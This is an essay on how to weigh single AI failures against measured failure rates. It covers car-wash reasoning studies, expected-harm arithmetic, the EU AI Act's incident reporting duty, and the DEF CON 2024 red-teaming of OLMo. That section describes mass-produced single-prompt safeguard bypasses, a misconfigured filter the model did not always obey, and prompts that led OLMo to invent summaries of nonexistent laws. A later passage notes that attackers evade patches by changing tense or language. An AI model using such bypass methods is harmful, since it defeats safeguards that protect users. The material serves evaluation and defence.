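The car wash question began as a single example, a social media post in which four chatbots recommended walking. Researchers have since studied it with all the methods that an error collection lacks. Wunderlich, who works for the AI company Opper, asked 53 models once each, and 11 correctly said "drive". He then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 never, and 15 some of the time. Six of the 11 models that were right at first failed at least once in the repeats, and one of them, Perplexity's Sonar, failed all ten times. GLM-4.7, which was wrong at first, was right in six of the ten.

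Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Ten tries with one prompt can't show this, since ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The five models that answered correctly all ten times could likewise have failure rates of up to 26%.

The instructions around the question can matter more than the choice of model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes tests that gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and a template for structuring its reasoning. With the template alone as its system prompt, Claude answered correctly all 20 times, and then all 100 times in a larger check. When the template was part of a longer prompt like those in commercial products, Claude answered correctly six times out of 20 with one prompt and never with another.

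Right answers to this question can be as misleading as wrong ones. Sonar Pro, another Perplexity model, correctly recommended driving, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the test where Claude answered correctly six times out of 20, only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested questions in pairs. A model that says "drive" may have realised that the car must be there, or it may just favour driving. The two explanations come apart if the user wants to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card, where the right answer is "walk". The researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios, such that changing a word or two removed the hidden requirement and reversed the answer that human raters preferred. They put each version to ten models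 seven times and calculated

selectivity = (share of cautious answers when the requirement applies) − (share when it does not)

where the cautious answer is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as driving. A model that always says "drive" scores 100% on the original questions but has a selectivity of zero.

| | Cautious answer when the requirement applies | Cautious answer when it does not | Selectivity |
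|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 84 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the questions that people usually ask, but only the fourth-best selectivity. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 87.6 points, was the only model to beat the raters, whose own score was inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed. The models were worst at noticing that an object must be at the destination. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. These results are from July 2026 and do not cover later models.

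The best support for the statistical argument comes from another experiment by Li and colleagues. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred walking or driving. The right answer is "drive" at every distance. Six of the models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In all seven, the preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, except that the car wash shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but apparently because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

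So the need for the car did influence these models, but distance could outweigh it. Both "they don't understand car washes" and "they understand but slipped" are too crude to describe this. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers where models averaged 40% on questions of this type, attributes the errors to knowledge that the models have but fail to activate.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise behind irrelevant numbers, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected questions that had made a model fail, so this figure isn't an everyday rate. They then retested four of the models on cases where the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. When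 the researchers pointed out the problem or asked only about the relevant fact, each model answered more than 90% of these cases correctly.

This shows that the models had the knowledge in those cases, but the fact that they noticed the problem had already suggested this. The retest left out the cases where a model gave no sign of noticing, which for Claude Opus 4.6 were three times as common as the retested cases (41.1% of all questions, compared with 13.2%). Wu and colleagues also found that a general instruction to check first whether the task was feasible substantially raised two models' scores. But every question in their set contains a trap, so a model that became suspicious of every question would also score higher. When Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models with their paired questions, only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by about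 four points.

### The bet that Alexander declined

Marcus and Alexander had argued about what such failures mean before GPT-4 existed. In 2022, after Alexander retested some old GPT prompts and found improvement, Marcus offered him a bet in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* If OpenAI gave Marcus and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same kind of system with more data, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he agreed they would.

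The bet would have settled very little. Two people who try 300 prompts in a day will find about 15 failures in a model that gets 95% of them right, and more if they choose prompts they expect the model to fail. Marcus later called it a "sucker bet" that Alexander had "wisely declined".

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what the failures showed. Marcus granted that newer models would make fewer glaring errors, but he thought the errors kept coming from the same underlying problem, the lack of a cognitive model of the world. He cared about whether the same general kind of failure recurred, not whether a particular prompt still failed. When Alexander wrote that Marcus took GPT's failures to "prove" that purely statistical AI was a dead end, Marcus replied that they were "evidence (not proof)". Alexander's post now says "provide evidence".

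Alexander doubted that the errors were even strong evidence. GPT-3 was about 100 times the size of GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better, and he saw no reason for the improvement to stop short of human ability. He also suspected that a human's model of the world is built from pattern-matching, which works well in an alert, educated adult and badly in a small child or a dreamer. If so, the third premise of the diagnostic argument is false, because matching patterns well enough would amount to understanding. He put the chance of this at close to 50%.

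A list of failures can't decide between these views, since both predict failures. To decide between them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked for a task that even a "GPT-10" would do poorly if it were built without new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a system just like GPT-3 but bigger could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. This prediction is a useful test because it could turn out to be false, but the "just bigger" condition has turned out to be hard to apply. OpenAI trained o1 specifically for reasoning, so a success by a model like that could be credited to either scale or new ideas.

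Alexander made a prediction that is easier to check. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. The tyre question shows that models still made such errors in July 2026. To find out whether they make few, someone would have to test models and ten-year-olds on the same questions, which must not have been chosen because a model got them wrong.

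## Acting on one failure before the rate is known

People often have to decide what to do about an AI failure before anyone has measured how often it happens. The 8-gram reply is weak evidence about the rate of wrong doses, but it may still be a good reason to add a filter the same afternoon. That decision also depends on how much harm each failure does and on the downsides of a remedy, neither of which should affect beliefs about the rate, which should depend only on the evidence.

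### Expected harm

The standard way to combine the rate with the harm is

expected harm = failure rate × number of uses × average harm per failure

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, defines risk in much the same way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The definition is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

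Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million dose questions a month. In 2% of its replies it misspells a brand name, which confuses the reader for a moment and does harm worth perhaps one cent. Once in ten million replies it recommends a dose that kills the user, and the company values preventing a death at €3 million. With these invented figures, the expected harm is

misspelling: 0.02 × 10,000,000 × €0.01 = €2,000 a month

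fatal dose: 0.0000001 × 10,000,000 × €3,000,000 = €3,000,000 a month

The misspelling is 200,000 times as common, but the fatal dose does 1,500 times as much expected harm.

### When the range of rates is enough

A remedy is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. We can judge this without an exact failure rate if every plausible rate leads to the same decision. Even if every reply contained a misspelling, the harm would be only €100,000 a month, so a fix that costs €150,000 a month can't be worthwhile.

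Suppose the chatbot that gave the fatal dose has given 100 million dose replies so far, and one death has come to light. The earlier calculation for 100 million conversations puts the lower limit on the rate at about one in four billion. The upper limit is less clear, because there may be other deaths that nobody has connected with the chatbot. The company could add a filter that stops the fatal replies and costs €5,000 a month, including the value of the correct answers it blocks. It could also suspend all dose answers, which would cost users €15 million a month in lost help.

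| Rate of fatal replies | Expected harm per month | Filter (€5,000) | Suspension (€15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 billion | €7,500 | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1 in 10 million | €3 million | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1 in 1 million | €30 million | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

The filter is worthwhile at every rate in the table, so the company should add it without waiting for a measurement. But if suspension is the only remedy that works, the decision depends on the rate, because suspension is worthwhile only above one in two million.

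By the rule of three, about six million test replies without a fatal dose would show that the rate is probably below one in two million. Suppose this test takes a week, about a quarter of a month. The expected harm from answering questions during that week is €7.5 million if the rate is one in a million and €0.75 million if it is one in ten million. Suspending the answers for the week costs €3.75 million. If these are the only two possible rates, the company should suspend the answers during the test if it thinks the higher rate is more than about 44% likely. Otherwise it should keep answering until it has the result.

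### How long a clean test has to be

Kaur uses a similar comparison of costs to work out how strong the evidence from a clean test must be. A developer has to decide whether to release a model whose failure rate may be acceptable or unacceptable. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is the better choice if, after the test, the odds that the model is unacceptable are no higher than 1/L. These odds are the prior odds (the odds before the test) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, so the likelihood ratio must be no higher than

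τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The developer should then release the model only if the test brings the probability that it is unacceptable below about 1%.

Kaur takes the acceptable failure rate to be half the unacceptable one. If p is the unacceptable rate, the number of clean trials needed is

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]

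This comes to about 914 trials at a rate of 1%, 9,203 at 0.1% and 92,096 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so these sets could meet the standard only at the 1% rate. The required number also depends on the prior odds. If the developer had good reason beforehand to think the model was only 10% likely to be unacceptable, about 4,800 clean trials would be enough at 0.1%.

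A regulator should not turn these numbers into a pass mark, because a model with an acceptable true rate of 0.05% would have only a 1% chance of completing 9,203 trials without a failure. The regulator could instead run a longer test and allow some failures. Fifteen failures in 30,000 trials favour 0.05% over 0.1% about as strongly as 9,203 clean trials do. One more failure would double the odds that the rate is 0.1%, and about 1,385 further clean trials would offset that failure.

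A loss ratio of 100 is also hard to reconcile with two rates that differ only by a factor of two. If expected harm is proportional to the failure rate, the acceptable model does half as much harm as the unacceptable one. If releasing either model also brings a benefit worth 100, a loss ratio of 100 requires the harm to be about 198 for the unacceptable model and 99 for the acceptable one. Releasing the unacceptable model then does a net harm of about 98, while delaying the acceptable one forgoes a net benefit of only about 1, so the acceptable model is barely worth releasing.

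If missing a danger would be 100 times as bad as a delay, it usually makes more sense to set the acceptable rate much lower. With an unacceptable rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate one hundredth of that, instead of half, about 4,650 clean trials would be enough, and a model at the acceptable rate would pass about 95% of the time.

### One event that triggers a duty to report

The EU AI Act doesn't wait for a failure rate. Providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must report every serious incident. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

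- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A system that works well a million times and then causes one death therefore falls under the duty. The provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an official online version of the reporting rules, also gives final deadlines. These run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

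| Event | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement (broadly, one that harms people in several member states) | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The first report may be incomplete.

The bar for reporting can reasonably be this low because a report does not automatically take the system off the market. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This stops a provider from quietly patching the failure and destroying the evidence.

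The duty does not yet have much practical effect. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it should take effect in practice when the classification does. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives that date as 2 December 2027 for certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

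Near misses also fall outside the definition. If a system recommends a dangerous dose to thousands of users and they all ignore it, there is no serious incident. The paracetamol chatbot might not even count as high-risk. Under Article 73, providers of AI systems that are medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, since medical-device law has its own rules for reporting injuries.

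### The flaw reports at DEF CON

An exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 set a much higher bar. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. To win the main bounty, participants had to show that the organisers needed to change the model card, the document that describes what a model should do and where it falls short.

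The judges graded each report on three criteria from the *Rubric* of AI Village, the group that hosted the event: whether the flaw violated the model card, whether published tests already covered it, and how good the evidence was. To assess the evidence, the judges wanted to know how participants had sampled their prompts, what they had changed in them and how many they had collected.

The model card stated some of its claims as rates, such as that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One answer to such a question is consistent with that claim, but if the model answered four out of 20, that would be good evidence against it. A model that refused exactly 95% of these questions would answer four or more out of 20 only 1.6% of the time. This calculation holds only if the participant chose the questions without knowing which ones the model would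 answer.

*How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how Colin Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report. He asked the language model OLMo for help with laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it made up summaries of them. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked, but the judges asked for 20 different prompts. After he added 12, the organisers changed the model card to warn that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and was no replacement for a qualified professional.

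His 20 prompts showed that the failure was not tied to one wording. They did not measure how often OLMo got legal questions wrong, because he had written them to bring out this failure. This evidence was enough to justify adding a warning to the model card, which takes almost no effort, but it would have been weak grounds for withdrawing the model.

Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. That would cover 148 reports at the lowest bounty of $50, but some bounties were $500, so the judges must have accepted considerably fewer. They sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the report gave a single example of a known kind of failure.

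The organisers had to change the rules during the event. Many participants knew how to find security holes, where one working attack is enough, and they submitted single prompts that bypassed OLMo's safeguards. The organisers explained in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* that single failures are easy to find in a system that behaves properly 99% of the time, since finding one takes 100 tries on average. They introduced two bounties, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then realised that they could mass-produce bypasses for $50 each, so the organisers stopped paying the lower bounty for them at the end of the first day.

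The small payments were still useful. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, but he kept going after winning some $50 bounties. He later produced two reports that earned $500 each, and he won a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues recommend rewarding single examples, with limits, while making systematic flaws the main goal.

The organisers had also set up the model incorrectly. When WildGuard, a separate filter, detected a harmful request or reply, it should have blocked it by inserting a fixed refusal. Instead, the organisers had configured it to prompt OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. They discovered this while processing the reports, many of which directly or indirectly reflected the faulty setup. So the single examples that the judges considered insufficient came partly from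 a systematic fault.

Some problems came from the software, because the organisers had planned the event in three months and combined four existing tools. Participants had no proper way to label each reply as safe or unsafe. McGregor and colleagues thought this feature would have improved the evidence more than any other addition. However, the system logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide their unsuccessful attempts. The judges checked the logs for some reports and found that the data did not support the argument.

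### What a report form should ask

A report form can collect this kind of evidence without requiring every user to run a study. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms have between seven and 53 fields. It then introduces a new form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. The new form accepts every kind of flaw, following a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others.

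The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Sorting reports by harm and intent is a sensible way to decide what to read first, because one injury may matter more than a thousand misspellings, but the answers don't show whether a failure is a one-off.

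To find out how often a failure happens, a developer has to be able to repeat it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model, its version, the reporter's location, and whether the person used the website, a direct software connection or another company's product. Most existing reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. With these details and the exact prompt, a developer can run the prompt 100 times and count the failures.

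A few more fields would separate a one-off from a statistical flaw, and they are close to what the DEF CON judges asked for.

| Field | One-off failure | Statistical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One, word for word | A set, with the rule for choosing them |
| Failures and tries | 1 in 1, or "not counted" | For example, 30 in 100 |
| Standard of comparison | The correct answer | The rate the developer claims, or the rate for similar prompts |

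None of these fields should be required to submit a report, because someone who has just received a dangerous dose has no reason to keep asking. "Not counted" is a useful answer as long as readers don't treat it as a rate.

### The dispute over acting on single cases

Critics of acting on single cases argue that it leads people to prioritize the most vivid failures. A shocking reply can reach millions of people, while a dull error in a benefits calculation may do more harm without anyone posting about it. Governments may do this too, since the US restricted Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, apparently over a single reported bypass.

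Developers who act on single cases may also be tempted to patch only the prompt that failed. In the earlier example, the failing paracetamol wording caused about one wrong answer per 3.3 million dose questions. If the chatbot gets 0.1% of all dose questions wrong, patching that wording prevents only about one in every 3,300 wrong answers. Kaur points out that a model can learn to refuse one wording of a request without becoming safer, since attackers can switch to the past tense or another language.

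Defenders of acting on single cases can accept all this and still use a case to decide where to look. At DEF CON, for example, reports of individual bypasses helped expose a fault in the filter that affected many other prompts. The developer can guard against narrow patches by testing the repair on wordings its engineers have not seen. Estimating expected harm also gives some protection against overreacting to a vivid case, because an embarrassing but harmless reply may not justify an expensive remedy even if it occurs at the highest possible rate.

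The opposing worry is that people remain exposed to the failure while everyone waits for its rate to be measured. This is most serious for rare, severe failures, because a test small enough to be practical will probably miss them, and the first evidence may be a death.

Waiting also gives developers a great deal of control, because they hold the records of how people use their systems and can choose which failures to count and whether to publish the result. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI companies describing their models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when other models could have the same flaw.

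Outsiders can measure common failures themselves, as those who want rates first can reply. Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it 300 dose questions, and the DEF CON participants tested OLMo without seeing the developer's usage data. This is a good reply for failures that happen 1% of the time, but only the developer, or somebody with access to its records, can realistically count failures that happen once in ten million conversations.

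For rare and grave failures, a better approach is to act first, but temporarily. A regulator could require a warning or a filter after one genuine case, and lift the requirement once the developer publishes a count of failures and uses and lets independent reviewers check a sample. This would give the developer a reason to measure the rate quickly. But a filter that blocks dose questions also blocks correct answers, and some users who get no answer will guess. The regulator should therefore include those users in its estimate of expected harm, and set a date to review the measure even if the developer publishes nothing.
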